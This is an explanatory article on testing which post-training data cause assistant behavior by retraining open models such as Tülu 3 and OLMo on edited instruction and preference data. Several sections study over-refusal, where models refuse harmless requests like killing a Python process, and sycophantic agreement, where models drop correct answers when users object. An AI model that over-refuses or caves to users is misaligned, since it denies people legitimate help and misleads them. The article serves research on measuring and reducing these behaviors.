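# Testing what causes model behavior by retraining on edited instruction and preference data

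## How open post-training works and how the behaviors are measured

Counterfactual retraining tests which training data cause a language model's behavior. A researcher changes one part of the data, repeats the training run with everything else unchanged, and compares the new model with the original. Most such experiments concern post-training, the stages that turn a base language model into an assistant. Post-training strongly affects whether the assistant refuses a dangerous request, mistakenly refuses a harmless one, or abandons a correct answer because the user objects.

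The method needs the original data, which for most assistants only the developer has. The main exceptions are the Tülu and OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. The *Tülu 3* paper (Lambert, Morrison et al., 2024) reports that none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, had released its post-training data by November 20, 2024.

### From base model to assistant

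Developers train a base model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over trillions of tokens, most of them from web pages. The trained model continues whatever text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may produce an answer or more questions, depending on what would probably come next on a web page.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports that this pretraining takes at least 90% of the computation for OLMo 2. Mid-training takes the rest. It is a shorter run on the best web documents, academic text and synthetic mathematics, and it fixes weaknesses left by pretraining. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a mid-training mix of 100 billion tokens that deliberately includes instructions and worked reasoning. So a base model may have been trained on something like assistant data before post-training begins, and editing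 the later stages will not undo that.

Post-training starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects prompts, pairs each with a response worth imitating, and trains the model to give every token of that response a higher probability. For Tülu 3, people wrote some of the responses, and OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4o wrote many others. At this stage, a model learns both refusals and list formatting by copying examples.

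The next stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model to favor one response over another. Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues sampled four responses per prompt from a pool of 22 models and had GPT-4o rate each one from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. None of the ratings was for safety. They chose the response with the highest average and picked the rejected one at random from those with lower averages. OLMo 2 follows much the same procedure with a different pool of models, while about half of OLMo 3's pairs match a large model's response with a small model's.

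The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model responds to problems whose answers a program can check, and only correct responses earn a reward. Walsh and colleagues used mathematics problems and prompts with checkable constraints, such as a fixed number of paragraphs. Ettinger and colleagues extended the stage to code and to general chat, where a language model grades the responses. RLVR has no example responses to imitate, so experimenters who want to edit this stage have to change the problems or the checker.

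### The DPO loss

A loss is the number that training tries to make small. For a single preference pair, the DPO loss is

$$
L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)
$$

and training lowers its average over all the pairs. The prompt is $x$, the chosen response $y_c$ and the rejected response $y_r$. The term $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to response $y$ after prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model as it stood when DPO began, normally the one that came out of SFT. The constant $\beta$ sets how much a given shift away from the reference model counts, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

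Suppose the prompt is "How do I kill a Python process?", the chosen response explains how to stop the program, and the rejected response declines to help with killing. At the first step, the model in training is identical to the reference model, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0)$, or 0.693. If later in training the log-probability of the explanation has risen from −40 to −38 and that of the refusal has fallen from −15 to −18, the log-ratios are +2 and −3. Multiplying their difference, 5, by a $\beta$ of 0.1 gives 0.5, so the loss is now $-\log \sigma(0.5)$, or 0.474. The pair's weight in the gradient has also fallen by about a quarter, because it shrinks as the gap between the log-ratios widens.

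The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the changes in the two log-probabilities. If both had fallen, the explanation's by 1 and the refusal's by 6, the loss would still be 0.474. DPO can therefore reduce the loss on a pair while making the chosen response less likely than before.

Deleting the pair removes its term from the average in the formula. Relabeling it, which means swapping $y_c$ and $y_r$, flips the sign inside $\sigma$. The model with a loss of 0.474 on the original pair has a loss of 0.974 on the swapped one, and training now pushes it toward the refusal. In theory, then, relabeling a pair has a stronger effect than deleting it.

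Lambert and colleagues trained Tülu 3 with a variant that divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in its response. People and language models tend to prefer longer responses, and the division is meant to keep that bias out of the trained model. Tülu 3's $\beta$ of 5 is not comparable with the 0.1 above because it multiplies a per-token average.

### What a rerun needs

Many companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produced. With the weights, anyone can run the model or train it further. Further training shows how new data change a finished assistant, but the aim here is to explain how the original data changed the base model. Walsh and colleagues similarly complain that weights-only releases contain only the end product of a long process.

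A recipe that others can repeat has to include the training code and the exact mix and version of the data. Lambert and colleagues noticed that models from their own training framework lagged behind models from other setups, and traced most of the gap to the way common software averages the loss over tokens. Settings that work for one model may not work for another. OLMo 2 needed much higher learning rates (the size of each update to the weights) than Llama 3.1 did under the same recipe. A researcher who wants to edit only the DPO data also needs the SFT checkpoint, the saved weights from which DPO started.

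For these reasons, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) chose OLMo 2 for the retraining experiments in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*. They call OLMo the only recent and competitive model family that qualifies, but that now looks too strong, because *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the Swiss model Apertus 1.5 8B as having known training data and a released checkpoint after each stage of post-training.

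Comparing checkpoints shows at which stage a behavior changed, without any retraining. On a safety average over six tests, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model scores 93.1 after SFT, 87.2 after DPO and 85.5 after RLVR. Most of the decline occurs during DPO. But that stage introduces both 271,409 preference pairs and a new training objective, so we can't determine from checkpoints alone which pairs, if any, caused the decline.

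The table gives the sizes of the three releases, with model sizes in billions of parameters (B).

| Release | Model sizes | Post-training stages | SFT examples | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 8B, 70B, 405B | SFT, DPO, RLVR | 939,344 | 271,409 (8B); 334,302 (70B) |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | SFT, DPO, RLVR | 939,104 (7B, 13B); 866,138 (1B, 32B) | about 366,700 (7B); about 377,700 (13B) |
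| OLMo 3 Instruct | 7B, 32B | SFT, DPO, RLVR | 2,152,112 | 259,922 |

Tülu 3 is open only from post-training onward. It starts from Llama 3.1, whose weights Meta published without the pretraining data, whereas the OLMo releases also cover pretraining. This difference is minor for an experiment on SFT or DPO data. It matters more when a behavior persists after every edit and may come from the base model, because researchers can't check Llama's pretraining data for the cause.

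OLMo 3's post-training data is called Dolci, with separate sets for each stage and for two lines of models: Instruct, which answers directly, and Think, which writes out its reasoning first. Ettinger and colleagues start Instruct's supervised fine-tuning (SFT) from the Think model after its own SFT, because this raised benchmark scores, so a full rerun of Instruct has to begin with Think's data. The largest parts of Dolci Instruct SFT are 310,572 reasoning problems with checkable answers, 302,406 prompts from WildChat (a collection of real conversations with chatbots) and 227,579 examples of tool use. Its three safety datasets hold 110,295 examples, about 5% of the total. Tülu 3's smaller mix has nearly the same number of safety examples, 110,983, which make up about 12% of it.

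Dataset counts can differ between papers. Xiao and Aranguri give 378,341 pairs for the OLMo 2 preference data they used, about 3% more than the number of prompts that Walsh and colleagues report for the 7B model. Reruns also differ in how much of a recipe they repeat. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes one that follows OLMo 3's SFT stage, with 2.1 million examples, and its DPO stage, with 150,000 pairs, but leaves out RLVR.

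Some experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices that it adds to them. A LoRA run needs much less computation than full training, but it doesn't exactly repeat the original training if that recipe updated every weight.

### Measuring refusal, over-refusal and sycophancy

The harmful response rate is the share of responses to harmful requests that a judge marks as harmful. If a user asks for a cruel message to send to a classmate and 7 of 100 sampled responses supply one, the rate for that prompt is 7%. Sampling many responses matters because a model chooses its words partly at random and may refuse a request a dozen times before it complies. Xiao and Aranguri sample 100 responses to each of 120 prompts.

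That makes 12,000 responses per model, too many for people to read, so the judge is usually another large language model (LLM). It receives the request, the response and written grading instructions, and returns a mark. Xiao and Aranguri used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and checked its marks against human labels. GPT-4o rated responses for Tülu 3 in a similar way, but its marks went into the training data. The choice of judge made little difference to the Tülu 3 models. When five different judges labeled the same 10,000 prompts, the models trained on their labels had average scores between 56.6 and 57.3.

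Judges still have biases, and Ettinger and colleagues observe that they tend to favor longer responses. Errors that affect both models in a comparison equally mostly cancel out, but a bias about length or style may not, because an edit to the training data can change how long the responses are.

A model that refuses everything has a harmful response rate of zero, so studies also report over-refusal, the refusal of safe requests that resemble harmful ones. A common test is XSTest, a set of prompts that Röttger and colleagues published in 2024. The question about the Python process is an example of such a request. The word "kill" looks alarming, but the request is innocent, so a refusal counts as an error. Xiao and Aranguri found that OLMo 2 7B refused 14.4% of XSTest's safe prompts after SFT and 6.8% after DPO. Preference training therefore reduced over-refusal, which is an improvement only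 if the model did not also start complying with requests it should refuse.

Sycophantic agreement means giving up a correct answer because the user objects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measures it with two-turn conversations. For example, a user asks which planet is closest to the Sun and offers Venus, Mercury, Earth and Mars. The model picks Mercury, and the user replies that this is wrong. The conversation counts as sycophantic if the model then switches to Venus. The published rate is an average over 11 wordings of the objection, some more forceful than others, and 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and general knowledge.

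Blank and colleagues picked the 1,000 questions so that every model in their study answers all of them correctly at first, which makes a changed answer hard to attribute to ignorance. The rate therefore covers only questions the models find fairly easy, and a model that keeps its answers on those might still change them on questions where it is less certain. The rate also does not measure flattery, which Blank and colleagues treat as a separate kind of sycophancy.

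### One edit and one rerun

In one of the simplest experiments of this type, Lambert and colleagues removed the safety datasets from Tülu 3's SFT mix, retrained Llama 3.1 8B on the rest, and gave the new model the same tests. Its safety average was 74.7, compared with 93.1 for the model trained on the full mix. The MMLU score barely changed (62.1 to 62.0), and the grade-school math score rose from 76.2 to 76.9. The average over all twelve benchmarks fell by 2.1 points, about 1.5 of which came from the safety score.

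The paper's conclusion that safety data are "generally orthogonal" to the rest of the mix is roughly right, though several other scores, including those for coding and for following precise instructions, fell by one to two points. Because the safety data were removed all at once, the result does not show which of the roughly 111,000 examples were responsible for the effect. A model trained without any of them still scored 74.7 on safety, so a good part of its safe behavior must come from the other instruction data or from the base model.

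## What a retraining comparison can and cannot prove

A retraining comparison can show the effect of an edit only to the extent that it separates the edit from everything else that changed. When Lambert and colleagues removed the safety datasets from Tülu 3's SFT mix, the safety average fell by 18.4 points. The missing data may not account for the whole drop, because training the same model twice on the same data gives two somewhat different models, and removing data also shortens the training run.

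### The effect of an edit

Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, and the training seed fixes them. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat each run as one draw from a distribution of possible models, which depends on the training data. The effect of an edit is then a difference between two averages:

$$
\text{effect} = \mathbb{E}_s[m(D', s)] - \mathbb{E}_s[m(D, s)]
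$$

Here $m(D, s)$ is the measured behavior, such as the harmful response rate, of the model trained on data $D$ with seed $s$. The original data are $D$, the edited data are $D'$, and $\mathbb{E}_s$ is the average over seeds. When the edit removes examples, Mlodozeniec and colleagues call the same difference, with the sign reversed, the mean influence.

Experimenters estimate each dataset's average result from a few runs, sometimes only one. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, model the result of a run as the average for its dataset plus noise with a mean of zero. Averaging $R$ independent runs divides the variance of the noise by $R$. With one run per arm, the difference between the arms includes the full noise from both. Suppose the harmful response rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5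 percentage points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 2.1 points, so an observed drop of 2 points is weak evidence of a real effect. Four runs per arm would halve the standard deviation of the difference to about 1.1 points.

Noise from the random seed can be large. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 when only the seed changed. Published error bars often leave out this variation. Xiao and Aranguri, for example, compute theirs by resampling the 120 test prompts, which accounts for variation between prompts but not between training runs.

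A retraining comparison measures how a data edit changes the models a recipe tends to produce, not how it would have changed one particular model. *MAGIC* (2025) draws this distinction for attribution methods, which normally predict the average behavior of newly trained models rather than how a specific existing model would have turned out with other data. If the released model happens to be unusually compliant for its recipe, an edited rerun will probably look safer even if the edit did nothing. A fair comparison therefore uses a rerun of the original recipe as the control, not the released checkpoint.

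Averages can also hide how much retrained models differ from one another. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training example whose removal changed the average prediction only modestly but made the retrained models disagree much more. A recipe that gives a harmful response rate of 5% every time has the same average as one that gives 0% or 10% with equal chance, but the difference would matter to a developer who trains and ships only one model.

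### Why reusing the seed is not enough

Giving both runs the same seed is a poor way to reduce the noise when the edit removes examples. If a program shuffles 378,341 pairs and then uses the same seed to shuffle the 348,341 that remain after an edit, it will generally produce two different orders, and the models will train on different batches from the first step.

*LoRIF* (2026), a paper on a faster attribution method, describes a more careful procedure. For each of 50 seeds, it compares a small GPT-2 model trained on 1,024 text sequences with 50 models that were each trained without one of those sequences. Within a seed, all 51 models start from the same weights and use the same data order. Removing a sequence shrinks its batch from eight sequences to seven and leaves the other batches unchanged. Measuring the effects of 50 examples this way took 2,550 training runs.

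Even then, two runs can produce different models. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) compares two runs that share a seed, but one has a single weight multiplied by 1.001 early in training. After 128 passes over the data, the two models disagreed on 5.14% of their predictions, compared with 5.19% for models trained with entirely different seeds.

The same tiny change had much less effect in short runs. That is encouraging for post-training, which makes few passes over its data and starts from a pretrained model. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found that pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialized ones. But stability varied greatly between tasks, and more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable. A shared seed may therefore cancel some of the noise in a DPO rerun, but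 measuring how much requires repeated runs.

If both runs make the same number of passes over their data, the run with fewer examples takes fewer optimizer steps, whatever seed is used. Removing 30,000 of OLMo 2's 378,341 preference pairs, for example, cuts the steps by about 8%. *LoRIF* notes that its comparisons with the full-data model include this effect. Holding the number of steps constant avoids it, but the model then sees each remaining pair more often.

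### Four ways to edit the data

| Edit | Question it answers | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Remove examples | Does the behavior still appear without them? | Fewer steps, and a larger share for all other data |
| Relabel preference pairs | How does the behavior respond if the preference points the other way? | The model now learns an opposite lesson |
| Add examples | Can they produce or strengthen the behavior? | More steps, and a smaller share for all other data |
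| Regenerate responses | Does it matter which model wrote the responses to these prompts? | Length, style and quality, all at once |

Relabeling usually has the largest effect per example. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) retrained classifiers on edited versions of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labeled photographs with 50,000 training images. For half of the test images, they could make the retrained classifiers get the answer wrong by removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training images, or by mislabeling 35.

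Relabeling preference pairs has a stronger effect than removing them, but that effect is harder to interpret. Relabeling a pair that rewards harmful compliance removes that reward and also adds one for refusal. If the harmful response rate then falls, the new reward could account for the whole drop, and the original pairs might have had no effect. Removing the pairs adds no new reward, so it gives better evidence of what the original data did. Relabeling may still be the better edit for a developer who just wants a safer model.

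Regenerating responses can reveal causes that reading individual examples would miss. Blank and colleagues kept the prompts from one half of OLMo 3's preference data and had different pairs of teacher models write the responses. In the original pair, a large Qwen3 model wrote every chosen response and a tiny one wrote every rejected response, and the student's rate of sycophantic agreement was 35%. When the teachers swapped roles, the rate was 0.6%. The prompts were the same, so they can't explain the gap. But two teachers differ in many ways besides sycophancy, and Blank and colleagues could only limit those differences by taking both teachers from the same model family.

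### Controls

A size-matched random control edits the same number of randomly picked examples in the same way. In Xiao and Aranguri's test, OLMo 2 7B had a harmful response rate of 7.63% on harmful requests that end with a harmless formatting instruction. When they relabeled the 30,000 pairs that their attribution method ranked as most responsible and repeated DPO, the rate fell to 1.66%. Relabeling 30,000 random pairs instead lowered it to 4.96%. So relabeling as such seems to account for almost half of the drop, and only the other 3.3 percentage points are evidence that the method picked the right pairs.

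Other tests suggest why random relabeling helped. The model's score on grade-school math fell from 72.5% to 68.5%, and its over-refusal rate on XSTest rose from 6.8% to 10.8%. Both moved back toward the SFT model's scores of 53.8% and 14.4%. Reversing 8% of the pairs probably weakens much of what DPO teaches, which here includes harmful compliance. The instruction-following score rose slightly, which doesn't fit this pattern.

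Removing an equal number of random pairs may not be an adequate control. If all the suspect pairs are about dangerous topics, removing them also leaves the model with less training on those topics, and a control drawn from the whole dataset does not account for that. A stricter control would remove random pairs that are on the same topics as the suspect pairs and similar in length.

A positive control shows whether the experiment could have found a cause if there was one. The experimenter mixes examples from a known bad source into ordinary data, checks that the model learns the bad behavior, and then runs the usual ranking, removal and retraining. If the retrained model still shows the behavior, the method has missed a known cause, so its failure to find one in the real data is only weak evidence that none is there.

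Blank and colleagues had a similar control, a dataset on which their method was known to work. They used a published technique to select the 25,000 pairs that should make a student most sycophantic, and compared training on those pairs with training on 25,000 random ones. On OLMo 3's data, the selected pairs made little or no difference. On Tulu 2.5, an older preference dataset, the technique worked as its inventors had reported, so a faulty implementation is unlikely to explain the failure on OLMo 3.

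If removing the suspect data eliminates the behavior, the experimenter can also add that data to a different dataset, such as one made up only of coding problems, that produces a model without the behavior. This is more informative than returning the data to its original dataset, which only recreates the original recipe. If the behavior appears in the new setting, but not when the same number of random examples is added instead, the suspect data can produce it in more than one context.

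### Necessary, sufficient or redundant

As an invented example, suppose a training mix contains two sources of safety examples, A and B. The model refuses 20% of harmful requests after training with neither source, 90% with either one alone, and 92% with both. Removing either source from the full mix lowers the refusal rate by only 2 points, but removing both lowers it by 72, and adding A to a mix with neither raises it by 70. An experimenter who only removed one source at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters much.

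Removing a source tests whether it is necessary for the behavior given the rest of the data, and adding it tests whether it is sufficient. The two sources in the example are redundant, so each is nearly sufficient and neither is necessary. Most ablations remove one source at a time, so they tend to underestimate the effect of any source that has a substitute elsewhere in the data.

The Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing credit, averages a source's contribution over every order in which the sources could join the mix. A adds 70 points if it joins first and 2 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, 36. B's value is also 36, and the two add up to the full 72 points.

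Suppose the invented numbers were instead 20% refusal with neither source, 20% with either one alone and 92% with both. Removing A from the pair would then lower refusal by 72 points, and adding A to neither source would change nothing, but A's Shapley value would still be 36. Because the Shapley value averages these two effects, it can't distinguish sources that replace each other from sources that only work together. Someone deciding whether to drop A needs to know whether refusal will fall by 2 points or 72. Computing the average also requires many models, four for two sources and 1,024 for ten, before any repetition over seeds.

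Blank and colleagues found redundancy in real preference data. They trained on random samples of the OLMo 3 pairs that contain one response from the large Qwen3 model and one from the tiny one, and about 75,000 pairs were enough to reach the sycophancy of the full DPO model. They infer that over 70% of the whole dataset could be removed without changing this behavior. That holds if all the remaining pairs are of this type. But only about half of the dataset is of this type, so a random cut to 75,000 pairs would leave about 36,000 of them, which their experiment suggests is too few.

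### Datamodels

In principle, experimenters can estimate the contribution of every example at once. Ilyas and colleagues train many models, each on a random subset of the data, and record how each does on a given test input. They then fit a linear formula to the results:

$$
g(S) = \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i
$$

A datamodel is a fitted formula that predicts the outcome of training on a subset $S$ by adding a constant to the coefficients $\theta_i$ of the examples in $S$. The fit penalizes large coefficients and so sets many of them to zero, because most training examples should be irrelevant to any one test input. For image classifiers, the predictions for new subsets correlated with the actual average outcomes at above 0.99.

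This accuracy took many training runs. For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 models on random halves of the data, which was feasible because each took 17 seconds on one GPU. *DsDm* (2024) likewise describes the regression as optimal for linear datamodels but compute-intensive, because of all the retraining. Xiao and Aranguri needed a full DPO run on a 7-billion-parameter model for every edit. They report results for 40 edited models and give the compute required as one reason for studying a single behavior. Forty runs are far too few to estimate a coefficient for each of 378,341 pairs, but they might be enough to estimate one per source dataset, which is a more realistic aim in post-training.

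A linear datamodel also handles redundancy badly. Fitted to the first set of invented refusal rates, it predicts 37% refusal with neither source and adds 36 percentage points for each of A and B, which gives an impossible 109% with both. Ilyas and colleagues avoid impossible values by predicting how strongly a classifier favors the right answer over the highest-scoring wrong one, a quantity with no upper limit. The formula would still treat the contributions of redundant sources as independent.

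### One stage or the whole pipeline

Xiao and Aranguri start each rerun from OLMo 2's SFT checkpoint and measure the model after DPO. This shows the edit's effect on the DPO checkpoint. The final OLMo 2 model is also trained with reinforcement learning, which could shrink or increase the effect.

There is some evidence that changes made by DPO can last. Blank and colleagues measured sycophantic agreement in OLMo 3 7B at 12% after SFT and 32% after DPO, and the rate stayed roughly stable through reinforcement learning. But these results come from the original pipeline, so they don't establish that a model with less sycophancy after an edited DPO stage would keep that advantage. Reinforcement learning might push the edited and original models toward a similar level.

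After an edit to the SFT data, more training stages have to be rerun, and the data for those stages may depend on the original model. Some of the responses in Tülu 3's preference pairs came from the Tülu model in training. If an experimenter changes the SFT data but reuses the published pairs, the new model trains partly on text the old model wrote, which may bring back some of the old behavior. Sampling those responses again from the new model avoids this, but it also changes the preference data, so the result reflects both changes. A developer deciding what to ship needs that combined effect, but to find out what the SFT examples themselves teach, it's better to stop after SFT, as Lambert and colleagues did when they removed the safety data.

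### Attribution scores and checkpoint comparisons

Data attribution scores each training example by its estimated contribution to a behavior. This takes much less compute than retraining, and with hundreds of thousands of candidates, researchers usually need some such ranking to decide what to edit. But the scores only predict what retraining would show. *f-INE* (2025) reports that common scores change between training seeds, so removing the highest-scoring examples may not have a predictable effect. When *LoRIF* compared scores with the measured effects of removing single examples from GPT-2's training data, the average rank correlation was about 0.40 for the better of two methods. That is clearly above chance, but the ranking still gets many examples wrong.

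The natural test is to remove the top-ranked examples and retrain. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) does this for 100 test inputs and checks whether the retrained models get each one wrong, on average over three seeds. *LoRIF* uses a substitute for larger models. It trains the SFT checkpoint of OLMo 3 7B Think for one more step on the top-ranked examples and measures whether the target text becomes more likely. This shows that the examples can push the model in the expected direction, but not that the model would have behaved differently without them.

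When removing suspect data barely changes a behavior, the reason is unclear. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), removing the 30,000 OLMo 3 preference pairs that a sycophancy detector scored highest reduced sycophancy only slightly compared with baselines. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 pairs with a related method and had no more success. Either the scores missed the responsible pairs, or so many pairs contribute that the remaining ones are enough to cause the sycophancy. Blank and colleagues favor the second explanation, and the large effect of swapping the teachers supports it.

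Comparing checkpoints takes even less compute, but it can suggest the wrong cause. Sycophancy jumps during DPO in OLMo 3 but falls slightly during DPO in the published Tülu 3 8B checkpoints, so the two comparisons suggest opposite effects. When Blank and colleagues repeated DPO from Tülu's SFT checkpoint on the same prompts, with new responses from the two Qwen3 models, sycophancy more than doubled. DPO's effect on sycophancy therefore depends heavily on which models wrote the responses, which neither set of checkpoints could have shown.

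## Leaving out or adding whole safety datasets

Developers usually keep safety examples in separate, named datasets, so the simplest edit is to remove or add a whole dataset. In these experiments, safety data consistently make a model refuse more harmful requests. They may also make it refuse harmless ones, depending on the other training data.

### Tülu 3 without its safety data

Tülu 3's SFT mix includes three safety datasets. WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix supply 50,000 examples each, with both plain requests and adversarial ones disguised to get around a model's refusals. CoCoNot supplies another 10,983 and also covers requests that a model should decline for reasons other than danger, such as incomplete questions.

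Besides the run without all three, Lambert and colleagues retrained the model without each of three other parts of the mix, which overlap somewhat.

| Data removed | Safety average | Average of the other 11 tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1 | 57.1 |
| Safety datasets | 74.7 | 56.5 |
| WildChat conversations | 95.2 | 55.6 |
| Persona datasets (synthetic mathematics, coding and instruction-following tasks) | 93.9 | 55.3 |
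| Mathematics datasets | 93.5 | 55.0 |

The run without WildChat is a rough control. WildChat contributes 100,000 examples, nearly as many as the safety datasets, so removing it shortened training by about the same amount, but the safety average rose by 2.1 points. Shorter training therefore can't explain the 18.4-point fall after removing the safety datasets. That fall must come from the content of the safety examples.

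The table also supports the claim that safety data hardly affect other skills. Removing them lowered the average score on the other 11 tests by 0.6 points, while removing any other part lowered it by 1.5 to 2.1. Some of these differences are probably luck, since the full-mix model was the best of five seeds. Most of the larger changes in individual scores after removing safety data were drops, contrary to the usual worry that safety training makes a model less capable.

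But none of the 11 tests of other skills is designed around harmless requests that look dangerous. The safety average includes two tests that have such requests, XSTest and a WildJailbreak test, but gives them little weight. A model that refused every request would score 100% on the other four safety tests and 44% on XSTest, where 200 of the 450 prompts are unsafe. Its safety average would therefore be at least 74, about the same as that of the model trained without safety data. Lambert and colleagues report that contrasting harmless prompts, such as those in CoCoNot, helped prevent over-refusal, but their ablation table has no separate over-refusal score, so it doesn't show how much they helped.

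Their preference-data ablations are less informative about safety. They compare 14 mixes, some of which include CoCoNot prompts, but give only an overall average for each. These averages range from 60.5 to 62.3. The final mix has no separate safety dataset, though it reuses prompts from the SFT mix, including safety prompts. So we can't tell from these comparisons why the safety average falls during DPO.

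### Adding safety examples to general instructions

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, ran an early version of the opposite experiment. They added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions with responses from a commercial language model. The safety prompts came from an Anthropic collection of attempts to provoke harmful responses. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote them as instructions and wrote safe responses, most of which were refusals. Bianchi and colleagues then used LoRA to fine-tune LLaMA 7B on each mix, and found similar patterns with LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B.

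Without safety data, the 7B model gave unsafe responses to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions checked by hand. Harmfulness, as scored by a classifier trained on human ratings, began to fall with 100 safety examples. Adding 500 to 1,000, or roughly 2% to 5% of the training mix, reduced it substantially. Adding all 2,000 barely changed general ability. The score went from 77.2 to 77.1 on BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test, and from 79.7 to 79.3 on PIQA, a physical common sense test.

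Adding safety data also made the model too cautious about harmless requests. With 2,000 safety examples, it showed exaggerated caution on more than half of 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest, such as a question about killing weeds. Fifty prompts give only a rough estimate, but this rate is far too high for a useful assistant. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that this happened because the training data contained too few harmless prompts of this kind.

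Tülu 3 gives some support to this explanation. Safety examples make up 12% of its SFT mix, compared with 9% in the largest mix that Bianchi and colleagues tried. After SFT, the 8B model handled 90.4% of XSTest's prompts correctly. Even if every error had been a refusal of a safe prompt, the model would have refused only 43 of the 250 safe prompts, or 17%. This shows that a 9% share of safety data need not cause severe over-refusal, though the comparison is not controlled because the two studies differ in base model, prompts and scoring.

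### The trade-off between refusal and over-refusal

A model has to separate harmful requests from harmless ones using imperfect cues, such as alarming words. If training only makes the model more likely to refuse requests in general, it will refuse more of both kinds, but a model that gets better at telling them apart can refuse more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones.

In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) measured refusal of both kinds of request after training models on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, a widely used collection of human preferences. About 73% of the dataset concerns helpfulness. For the rest, people tried to provoke harmful responses and judged which of two responses was more harmful. Chehbouni and colleagues chose three older base models because they had not had extensive safety training, and trained each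 with SFT on the preferred responses and then with DPO.

They compared the helpful part alone, the full dataset, and a version that excluded every conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". Each cell below gives the share of unsafe XSTest prompts that the model refused, then the share of safe prompts it refused.

| Base model | Helpful part only | Full dataset | Filtered dataset |
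|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1% / 0.1% | 61.2% / 33.7% | 49.2% / 23.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.4% / 0.1% | 44.2% / 16.0% | 39.3% / 17.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | 1.0% / 0.1% | 62.5% / 26.0% | 59.3% / 21.4% |

Adding the harmless part raised both refusal rates in all three models. The rate on unsafe prompts rose much more, so the models also learned to distinguish somewhat between safe and unsafe prompts. Filtering then lowered both rates in GPT-2 and OPT. The gap between the rates, a rough measure of how well a model tells the prompts apart, hardly changed in these two models (27.5 to 26.0 points in GPT-2, 36.6 to 37.9 in OPT) and shrank from 28.2 to 22.2 in Pythia. On XSTest as a whole, filtering therefore mostly made models refuse less often, without consistently improving their ability to tell safe prompts from unsafe ones.

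Chehbouni and colleagues found better evidence that the model learned a specific bad association from the dataset by inserting each of the 50 identity terms into prompts about discrimination. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of the safe prompts containing "African American" but 20% of those containing "older". Filtering the dataset lowered the refusal rate for almost every term. Since filtering also lowered refusal in general, measuring how much of the drop came from the identity terms would require a control that removes the same number of examples at random.

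The preferred responses were often poor. In a manual check of about 4,200 preferred responses from the harmless part, only 11.8% refused properly or explained the problem. Another 44.5% were failures, such as nonsense or a claim not to understand, and 43.7% were harmful but less so than the alternative. DPO rewards all three kinds equally. After training on the full dataset, GPT-2 used the word "sorry" in 20% of its outputs, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpful part. Because Chehbouni and colleagues detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", their refusal rates probably include some replies that were just confused.

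Chehbouni and colleagues argue that much of the trade-off comes from poor data and a vague definition of harm, though many surveyed papers treat it as an unavoidable result of making models safe. Newer datasets have at least changed where the responses come from. For Tülu 3, GPT-4o wrote new responses to replace those from weaker models, so the SFT data no longer depend on which of two bad answers a crowdworker preferred.

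### Harmless look-alikes

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced the WildJailbreak dataset to avoid the over-refusal that Bianchi and colleagues found. The dataset's 262,000 examples fall into four groups: plain harmful requests, plain harmless requests that resemble them, adversarial harmful requests, and harmless requests written in the same adversarial style. Because the groups are separate, researchers can retrain without the harmless examples to see whether over-refusal rises, or without the adversarial ones to see whether the model complies with disguised harmful requests.

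*WildTeaming at Scale* reports that all four groups were necessary for balanced behavior. Training on either plain or adversarial examples improved the handling of the other kind, but a mixture gave the most robust protection. As the researchers added more WildJailbreak data to the Tülu 2 instruction data, safety improved gradually, and general ability, measured on more than 15 tasks, did not decline. Bianchi and colleagues had seen serious over-refusal with only 2,000 examples, nearly all of them harmful requests, so WildJailbreak's harmless look-alikes are a plausible reason for the difference.

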